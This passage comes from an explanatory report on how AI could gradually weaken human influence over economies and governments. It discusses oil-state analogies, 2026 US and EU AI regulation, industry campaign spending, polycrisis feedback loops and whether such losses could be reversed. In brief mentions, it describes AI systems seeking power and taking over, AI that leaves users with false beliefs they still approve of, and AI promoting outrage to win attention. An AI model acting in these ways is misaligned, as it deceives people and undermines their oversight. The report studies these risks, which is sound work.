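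Drago and Laine argue that powerful institutions look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an institution's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI brings in the money instead, only the threat gives institutions a reason to look after people. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, for example, but the state would no longer get its money back by training future taxpayers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine warn that a country that supported its people anyway could be at a competitive disadvantage.

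Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share of revenue from taxes on AI companies approached those oil shares, the curse might be starting.

The figure is easy to track but could mislead, because it would rise by the same amount if a parliament taxed AI profits to fund generous pensions. A rise would be a bad sign only if services or rights also began to shrink.

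### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists have argued for 25 years about whether oil makes governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those whose economies relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East.

Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it produces growth without the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy. All three have counterparts in an AI economy, where AI profits could fund handouts, AI could do the policing, and people might stop learning skills that nobody pays for.

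In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries with one another can make older differences between them look like effects of oil. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there, so oil isn't necessarily why it is less democratic than Denmark. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, and found that relying more on oil or minerals didn't make them more autocratic in the long run.

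Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed those data in 2014 and concluded that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. In that decade, many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the profit. If that change explains the finding, the danger depends on who receives the money. AI revenue currently goes to private companies, so a government would have to own those companies or tax them heavily to resemble a modern oil state. Until then, the companies would have the wealth and the leverage over government that comes with it.

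Other findings also suggest that oil's effect depends on the country. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman finds that where an oil industry is already established, even large increases in income have only a minor effect on the political system. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Ross's later review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The evidence that oil helps dictators survive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies.

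Oil money has also affected welfare very differently from country to country. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

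Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats spend oil money on the public when they fear a revolt. Omanis became healthier and richer this way, but gained little say over who governed them. If Eibl and Hertog are right, better surveillance could make future rulers less generous, because they would have less reason to fear a revolt.

### What Norway's success depended on

Norway has earned a lot of money from oil and still serves its citizens well. Its state fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But when Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, an honest and capable civil service, reliable courts and a watchful press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts how far countries without those advantages can copy it. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but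 those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which look more like Norway before oil than like Equatorial Guinea. However, Norway's government never stopped needing its people, since most of its revenue still comes from outside the oil industry and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and ministries. Norway therefore shows that a good government can survive large oil revenues, but not that it can survive losing every other reason to listen to its citizens.

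Unlike AI, oil runs out, which gives even selfish rulers a reason to develop other industries. But an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, while an oil field keeps producing even if a neighbour finds a better one. If competition drove AI prices down towards costs, there would be less profit for companies and governments to rely on.

### Fast action under secret rules

Governments that still want to protect people from AI may be too slow, too poorly informed or too dependent on AI companies to do it. The United States showed in 2026 that a government could act quickly against a leading AI company, but it was not very open about the rules it was applying.

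In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had very advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability would help decide which models qualified. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

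Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorises. The centre is a progressive think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

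Officials finished the framework at the end of July and have not published it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release. In their response on 30 October, officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These included the seven-page framework, letters and emails naming the partners who could use a model early, and a draft order that discussed the government's legal authority. Officials cited national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. They refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

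The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, since details of how it tests hacking ability might help hackers. It is harder to justify hiding companies' basic obligations from the public when large companies have read them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source AI were largely left out, so the secrecy may also favour the biggest firms.

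The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, voters would have no published rule to cite and might never find out.

### Dependence on suppliers

Governments rely on the AI companies they regulate. They need developers' cooperation to test models before release, and they buy AI for their own work. A company could use that dependence to win lenient treatment. It could also refuse to sell AI for a purpose it considers wrong.

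The US Department of Defense has been in dispute with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the dispute to Anthropic's insistence on safeguards for military use of its Claude models. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, so the department had at least one alternative supplier.

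The dispute can be read as a private company restraining a government or as a government resisting private control of its armed forces. Citizens might reasonably worry about both the government and the company. A supplier's refusal could protect them from an abusive government, but they can't vote the supplier out.

### Laws that take years

The White House finished a framework less than four months after the announcement of Mythos. In early December, its AI task force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Congress works more slowly but in public. By September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a full House vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

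*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
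| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Developers would have to meet government standards and pay for harm their models did to outsiders |

The SAFE AI Act would do most about opacity, because its evaluators could test models that a company uses internally and hasn't released. But most of its measures, apart from an emergency power to halt models, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it this month, officials would start applying most of its rules in mid-2028, although legislators had written them for the models of 2026.

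The European Union has already had this problem with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The Act became law in 2024. It is expected to take full effect in 2028, seven years after it was proposed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October).

Some of the EU AI Act already applies. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. But the EU has postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits, policing, migration and court cases, so the postponement also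 delays citizens' protection against their own governments' use of AI.

A delay doesn't necessarily mean that industry has captured the regulator. The same amendment added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the original rules demanded too much and that the EU postponed them without fixing them. In her view, Europe has trouble writing workable rules, and more political will wouldn't solve that.

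### Industry money and voters

AI companies and investors can also try to choose the legislators who regulate them. In the 2026 US elections, political groups funded largely by the industry spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Another, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

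The spending produced few visible victories. The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, so Leading the Future hasn't achieved its main aim either.

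But donors can have reasons to spend money besides winning close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may make the candidate more willing to listen to the donor later. Much of the money for tighter regulation also came from an AI company, which could influence what kind of regulation Congress considers.

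Public opinion pushes strongly the other way. A Quinnipiac poll, reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. Congress still hasn't passed any of the three proposals. Lobbying could be the reason, but voters could also disagree about what the law should require, since "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a licence.

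### When governments let software decide

Governments can harm people with automated decisions long before AI replaces their officials. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, used simple software to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year of work and honestly claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The software assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. It then records her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and she has to prove otherwise.

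The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way. The calculation was easy to understand, so opacity doesn't explain why the scheme lasted for years. Officials had received legal warnings before it started. A more capable system might have calculated the debts correctly, but it wouldn't have made officials listen to the warnings or the people who complained.

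Requiring an official to approve each decision may not help much. If she has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to find a missing payslip. If she needs another AI system to check the first one's work, she may have no independent way to tell whether either is right.

AI can also help a government reach people it would otherwise miss. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no complete register of household incomes. It used AI to estimate who was poor from satellite images and mobile phone records, and paid people through their phones. Emily Aiken and colleagues, who worked on the programme, reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this approach wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the alternatives the government had considered, which chose recipients by where they lived. People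 without phones could still miss out altogether. A full register would have done better, but Togo didn't have time to build one.

Software can also widen participation. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as human readers. If such tools prove reliable, a ministry could hear from far more people without hiring hundreds of staff to read their responses. But campaigners could also use AI to send thousands of fake responses, so officials would need a way to tell how many real people held each view.

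Taiwan avoided that problem by selecting participants at random. In 2024, its digital ministry invited about 450 citizens to discuss online scam advertisements. They met in small groups by video, and AI helped to summarise what they said. They supported making platforms share responsibility for losses from scams, and the legislature passed a law along those lines within months. Like Norway when it found oil, Taiwan was already a working democracy when it adopted the technology. The software made it easier to consult people, but politicians who had to face elections decided to hold the consultation and act on the results.

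## Whether the pathways strengthen or check one another

One part of society can respond to problems in another, as when citizens in Taiwan used their political system to act against scam advertisements that had made online information less trustworthy. But problems in one part can also weaken others. A town whose main employer automates may lose its newspaper a few years later because fewer residents can afford a subscription. With no reporter at its meetings, the council may then try less hard to bring back jobs. Whether AI causes separate problems or a general decline depends largely on which of these patterns is stronger.

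### How one harm can make another worse

Bales calls such a general decline a polycrisis. In his model, AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and accidents. These harms interact, so the total is much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone, and large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that many governments and companies still share power when the process begins, that people can, with AI's help, still keep up with events, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions.

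Two harms can do more damage than they would separately just because they happen at the same time. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 100 emergency patients a day. If an industrial accident injures 80 people one day and a blackout injures 80 on another, the hospitals can treat everyone. If both happen on the same day, 60 people go without treatment.

Bales therefore concentrates on harms that leave a society less able to deal with other harms. He describes four:

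- Unemployment and inequality can break the social contract. More people compete for a place in the elite, some of those who fail try to overthrow it, and an alienated public supports them. The unrest weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies can exhaust a society's capacity. At the peak of the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Britain's health service had little left for anything else. People who live through one disaster after another can also become defeatist.
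- Wealth can insulate elites. Someone with a private hospital and a gated community notices less of the damage and has less reason to repair it, but may hold much of the power to do so.
- Disinformation can degrade what people know. If they can't agree on what is going wrong, they will struggle to agree on a remedy.

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* illustrates the same mechanism with a city taken over by organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, so each crime makes the next one harder to prosecute. This is more like a deliberate seizure of power than gradual drift, because the gang weakens the police on purpose. Unemployment might weaken a newspaper or a court, but nobody chooses which institutions it damages, so some that could respond may be spared.

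Harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that reduces other harms, and that governments could use AI to become more capable. He mostly sets these effects aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. This is a good way to decide what to investigate, but it can't show that the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study.

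### Where the interactions could lead

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end. In the first, a few rulers, companies or countries gain extreme power and use surveillance and automated armies to keep it. In the second, AI systems make most of the important decisions. They compete on behalf of narrow groups or pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, and any group that stops using the systems falls behind. In the third, AI systems that seek power for themselves take over.

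A polycrisis would make an AI takeover easier because fewer people would be able to resist. Drift would make a coup easier for much the same reason. Concentrated power may also be easier to capture. Bales mentions a theory that Spain conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power in the south was already concentrated, so a single strike could win much of it. If that is right, a state that a few people control through AI is more vulnerable to an AI takeover than one with many independent centres of power.

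Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly.

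An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation has already divided people, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars. In this story, the slow damage that came before the attack is mostly to blame, because a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout in weeks.

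Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is mixed evidence, because the connections that spread the virus and the economic damage also helped scientists share data and develop vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered.

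The story is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these feedback loops and test them against historical data. They also don't know which warning signs would appear before a society's usual ways of containing damage stopped working.

### Why the economy, culture and the state might not correct one another

People who lose influence in one part of society can try to recover it through another. Workers who lose their wages can vote for redistribution, for example, and citizens with a corrupt government can read about it in the press and vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this might fail:

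- The same pressure to replace people with AI acts on the economy, culture and the state at once, so all three may be getting weaker when people need one of them to repair another.
- Power in one can buy influence in the others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, for instance, and the resulting laws and attitudes can make them more profitable still.
- When people use one system to make up for losses in another, they come to depend more on the one that is left.

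The first of these reasons doesn't require a feedback loop. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that spread from failures that share a cause. If a bank and a tax office use the same flawed AI model, both may fail on the same day without either affecting the other. Using different models would help, but cutting the connection between the two institutions wouldn't. So if wages, trust in news and public services declined together, that alone wouldn't show that the pathways were reinforcing one another.

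The third reason is sometimes called burden shifting. Suppose 1,000 people work for 20 employers of equal size, and each employer has a 5% chance of cutting pay each year. On average, 50 people a year have their pay cut, and they can look for work with the other employers. AI then replaces all 1,000 workers, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays each person their old wage.

Nobody is poorer. But if the government also has a 5% chance of cutting payments each year, any cut affects all 1,000 people at once. The chance of at least one cut over 20 years is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). People can't move to a different payer, and they can't strike because they no longer have jobs. The payment protects their welfare but makes it depend entirely on politics, which may also be getting worse.

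Redistribution could also strengthen the other systems. People with a secure income have more time for politics, can afford news, and can refuse bad jobs if other work still exists. These benefits depend largely on how people receive the money. Davidson's proposal to give everyone capital would leave them less exposed to each year's budget than a yearly payment would, although they would still need the law to protect what they own.

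State compensation for lost income may also fail to repair the political damage. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of what people value in their jobs and how it affects their politics, reviews evidence that workers who lose income to trade or automation tend to move towards anti-establishment parties. One explanation is that they resent losing status, which compensation may not restore.

Writers also disagree about where the decline would begin. *Memetic Capture* places the start in culture, and adds that bad regulation of the economy would speed up the adoption of AI and so distort culture further. Once such a loop is running, where it started matters less than how strongly each step affects the next.

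### A toy model of the loop

A simple calculation shows why the strength of the links matters so much. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a loss of 1 in the economy causes a loss of a in politics, and each unit lost in politics causes a further loss of b in the economy. The first round then adds ab to the economic loss, the next round adds (ab)², and so on. The total is

1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1/(1 − ab)

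as long as ab is less than 1. If ab is 1 or more, the losses never die away.

People may also respond to the damage, for example by passing a law. Suppose each unit of loss prompts a response that reduces the next round's loss by 0.5. With a = b = 0.9, each round's loss is then 0.31 times the previous one instead of 0.81 times, and the total falls from about 5.3 to 1/(1 − 0.31), or about 1.45.

| Strength of the links | Response | Total economic loss |
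|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.4 | None | 1.25 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.9 | None | 5.3 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.9 | 0.5 in every round | 1.45 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.9 | 0.5, but only after three rounds | 3.2 |
| a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | None | No limit |
| a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | 0.5 in every round | 3.4 |
| a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | 0.5 at first, then half as much each round | No limit |

Weak links add little, so two pathways can reinforce each other without causing a disaster. When the links are strong, a small change in their strength has a large effect. If a and b were both 0.95 instead of 0.9, the total would be about 10 instead of 5.3. A careful study could easily be wrong by 0.05, so researchers could measure both links fairly well and still not know how bad the outcome would be.

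Delaying the response by three rounds also more than doubles the total, from 1.45 to 3.2. The last row of the table represents Bales's main worry, that the damage will reduce people's ability to respond. The response in that row would have contained the loop if it had kept its strength, but it weakens each round and fails. Bales notes that feedback loops are most worrying when their effect fades slowly or not at all.

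The model leaves out culture and treats the links as constant. But people might ignore a small loss and respond strongly to a large one, which would weaken the loop as the damage grew. The economy can't lose more than it has, so "no limit" means the decline continues until something outside the model stops it.

### Backlash

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume continuous progress in AI and leave out how people would resist. In November, voters in the United States tried to interrupt that progress by backing nearly every ballot measure against data centres.

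The issue also affected who won office. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long held. In at least one race, the AI industry's economic power did not turn into political power. A Republican senator in South Carolina received $4.5 million from the industry and lost to an opponent whose advertisements attacked her over data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

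It is hard to know how much of this was about AI. Newsweek rated members of Congress on their AI policies and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But Republicans generally supported data centres more than Democrats did, so many of those who kept their seats may have been boosters too. The cost of living, corruption and President Trump's record were also major issues. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) claims only that opposition to data centres helped shape some key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

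Data centres are also unusually easy to oppose. Neighbours can see them and worry about electricity bills, and seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose one in their area. It is harder to see that a firm never advertised a trainee job or that a doctor is slowly losing a skill. Backlash may therefore be stronger against visible harms than against gradual ones. Still, if enough places refuse data centres, computing power will become more expensive, which could slow every pathway a little.

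Angry voters may also choose parties that make the problem worse. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyses about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. It notes that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. But in parliament, those parties mostly described AI as an opportunity and called for faster adoption, much like mainstream conservatives. Workers who vote for them after losing jobs to automation may therefore help elect governments that encourage more of it.

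### What researchers have measured

Few studies measure how one pathway affects another. The best evidence concerns the link from work to politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) uses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This held after the researchers accounted for differences in background and political views.

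To test whether the belief itself had an effect, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read either that AI would replace human labour or that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in decisions about AI. If the effect lasts, it could weaken people's response to job losses when they need to respond, as Bales fears.

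However, the experiments compared a gloomy message with a hopeful one, so the difference could partly come from the hopeful message raising trust. They also measured what people said after reading a text rather than what they did after losing a job. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that people's beliefs might change if they heard that democratic choices can still shape AI's future. If this works, it would be an easy way to weaken the link.

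Other studies found a small response or none. In a survey experiment reported in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. In *What is Work For?*, workers who valued work for its community and those who valued it for status were more favourable to redistribution if they expected AI to take their jobs. Among those who valued community, the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and the study can't show that fear of AI caused it.

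Fear of losing work seems to make some people withdraw from politics, which would strengthen the loop, and to make others demand more redistribution, which would weaken it. Nobody has compared the two effects in the same population over time.

Parliaments haven't yet responded much either. Chueri and Törnberg found that AI's effects on work still came up in fewer than 1% of speeches in 2026. When speakers did discuss what to do, they mostly wanted to encourage AI:

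| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Support adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Burden shifting is therefore still a distant problem, since hardly anyone in parliament is proposing the payments that would make people dependent on the state. The low figure for compensation may reflect how few jobs AI has clearly eliminated so far. It is less reassuring that the governing parties, which are in the best position to respond early, were the least inclined to do so. They were more enthusiastic about adoption than opposition parties, which more often described AI as a threat.

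There is even less evidence for the return link, from weaker politics to further economic losses. *Resilience* (2026), a paper on how societies break down and recover, notes that researchers have models of many kinds of cascading failure but no comprehensive account of how different parts of society affect one another, especially when politics is involved. Researchers could start by comparing regions where AI displaces workers at different speeds. They would need to check whether turnout and local reporting fall first in the worst-affected regions, and whether those regions then attract fewer jobs or get weaker protection for workers.

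### Policy myopia

Sahoo (2026) tries to model the whole process in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, arguing that governments will pay too much attention to visible crises and too little to slow, serious risks. AI systems that compete for attention would make this worse by promoting whatever provokes the most outrage. Officials would respond to one emergency after another, experts in prevention would leave or move to crisis work, and governments would hand more decisions to AI because it was faster. Eventually nobody would be able to challenge those decisions, and the AI would keep applying outdated values.

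Each step is plausible. For example, a health ministry that moves its epidemiologists to an outbreak has fewer people left to prevent the next one. Sahoo also claims to show that the process becomes irreversible, usually within 15 to 20 years, but the model can't support that conclusion.

The model tracks C, the capacity of human institutions to question and change what AI recommends. Each year,

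next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

where D is the share of decisions that people have delegated to AI. An institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement loses 17% of its capacity a year and has about 16% left after ten years. Nothing in the equation allows capacity to rise. Even if an institution took back every decision and practised constantly, it would only stop getting worse.

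Sahoo tests faster and slower rates of decline and concludes that irreversibility doesn't depend on the rates chosen. That is true because the equation rules out recovery whatever the rates are. The paper also reports that the most ambitious reforms would restore capacity, but the printed equation can't produce that result.

Real institutions hire and train people. If this restored a tenth of their missing capacity each year, their losses would be serious but not irreversible. With Sahoo's rates of decline, an institution that delegated everything would settle at about 37% of its original capacity instead of falling towards zero, and one that delegated half its decisions and stayed in practice would settle at about 71%.

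The rates come from other subjects, such as outsourcing in manufacturing and the privatisation of prisons. Sahoo cites a 2009 paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, for the claim that unused mental skills fade by 10% to 20% a month.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell by 39% after inflation, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and never recovered from the financial crisis. This might show that emergencies crowd out prevention, but the data do not concern AI, and Sahoo acknowledges that they cover a single country and that the rates of decline are very uncertain. The paper also describes the 2007 figure as 86% of all federal spending, but the federal government spent well over $2 trillion that year, so $150 billion was less than a tenth of the total.

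The paper is more useful as a source of ideas to test. Sahoo recommends protecting prevention budgets from being diverted in emergencies and limiting how much companies can spend to influence politics. In the toy model, such a spending limit would weaken the link from the economy to politics. Sahoo also warns that a formal system for appealing AI decisions could do harm if it reassured people while almost no appeals succeeded.

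One of Sahoo's proposed warning signs is officials challenging AI recommendations less often. That could also happen because the recommendations had improved. To tell the difference, a government could put known errors into a small sample of test cases each year and count how many its officials catch.

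## Whether the losses would be noticed and could be reversed

If a ministry's officials have stopped catching the AI's errors, the ministry could retrain them, provided somebody notices the problem and the ministry can cope while they learn. People may also fail to notice larger losses of influence, and by the time they do, regaining that influence may require sacrifices they cannot make.

### Losses that are easy to miss

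People often can't tell that these losses are happening. The Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot did worse in the exam but believed they had learned as much as everyone else. Claude users tended to approve of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. In Korinek and Suh's equations, a strike can lose nearly all its effect while wages stay the same.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide the loss of human influence in the economy too. GDP might grow quickly even as more and more output went into computing infrastructure and calculations that no human understands, since all of that output would count towards GDP. They therefore propose tracking human influence directly, but governments and researchers collect little of the data this would require.

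| Proposed measure | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | Figures for the shares of income that go to labour and to capital | A separate figure for AI, which national accounts mix in with other capital |
| Decisions made without people | Public registers of government algorithms in a few countries, including Britain and the Netherlands | The number of decisions each system makes, how often anyone overturns one, and comparable data for companies |
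| Human-made share of widely consumed content | Estimates of how much new text AI writes, such as Graphite's | Data on what people actually read, watch and listen to |

The gap in the last row matters because AI's share of what is produced can differ greatly from its share of what is consumed. Suppose AI writes five of ten new articles and each gets 10 readers, while people write the other five and each gets 1,000. AI has written half the articles but accounts for about 1% of the reading. Large platforms know what their users look at, but to measure AI's share they would also need a reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI made it.

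Testing whether people can take a task back from AI would be more informative than measuring how much AI does. AI could produce half of a country's output while voters and owners still decided what it was for, so even perfect figures would not show whether people were still in control. A council could switch off its benefits software for one day a year and ask staff to handle the claims. A week's backlog would suggest that staff could still do the work, but slowly. If nobody could work out what a claimant was owed, the council would learn that its staff had lost the skill, perhaps while some retired officials could still teach it.

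### What makes a loss hard to undo

A loss is hard to reverse if people could do so only by giving up a lot of money, time or safety. It is locked in if the people living with it can no longer reverse it. Four obstacles make reversal harder, and each can cause lock-in under some conditions.

First, skills disappear with the people who have them. Imagine a country with 1,000 translators, spread evenly over 40-year careers, that stops training new ones. After 20 years, 500 are left. If the country then resumes training through five-year apprenticeships, the 375 translators who have at least five years left before retirement could each train one person, bringing the total to 750 by year 25. If it waits until year 36, every remaining translator will retire before an apprenticeship is finished.

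Books, recordings and AI tutors could still help people relearn how to translate. This would work well if the country simply wanted more human translators, but less well if people wanted the skill back because they no longer trusted the AI, since they would be relying on it to teach them.

Dependence on AI infrastructure is more urgent, because people may need the system every day. If a city has food for three days and would need two years to build a supply network that runs without AI, it can't just turn the AI off. It could build the second network while the first keeps running, but whoever controls the first would have to allow that. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a case in which people would have little to go back to, because firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive if people's share of spending became very small.

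Competition is a different kind of obstacle to reversing the losses. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety pays the whole cost, while the benefit goes to society. Suppose each of ten companies could give up a risky use of AI at a cost of £5 million, and each withdrawal would be worth £1 million to every one of the ten. A company that withdrew alone would lose £4 million, but if all ten withdrew, each would gain £5 million. The companies can still withdraw together as long as they can make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

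The hardest obstacle to reversing the losses is probably that the people who gain from them hold power. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues wrote that the developers of AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone." The experts rated users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk but at most moderately responsible for dealing with it, partly because these groups have so little leverage.

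Even entrenched rulers can fall, though. Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile's 1973 coup, lost a referendum on his rule in 1988. Other members of the junta refused to help him stay in power despite the result, and an elected president took office in 1990. This case is only partly reassuring, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would need such colleagues less.

### Low influence now and permanent loss

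In the middle of Pinochet's rule, most Chileans had very little say over their government, but they had not lost it for good. In an October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish people's current influence from their chance of regaining it, and argue that a claim of permanent loss needs its own evidence.

Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable. It isn't enough to show that the loss has lasted a long time or that the estimated chance of recovery is low, because recovery could still happen. When people have delegated decisions to AI, permanence depends on whether they still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that could change the arrangement. If they have all three, heavy reliance on AI may be unwise, but it isn't permanent disempowerment.

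This demanding standard counts against some of the more confident claims about gradual disempowerment. Sahoo's model, for example, assumes permanence instead of giving evidence for it. But the best evidence that a loss is permanent would be many failed attempts to reverse it, and by then it would be too late to prevent the loss. Governments therefore have to act on earlier, weaker evidence that losses are becoming harder to reverse.

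Sienicki and Sienicki also show why it is a mistake to look only for disasters. They divide the probability of an existential outcome, such as extinction or a permanent loss of agency, into two parts:

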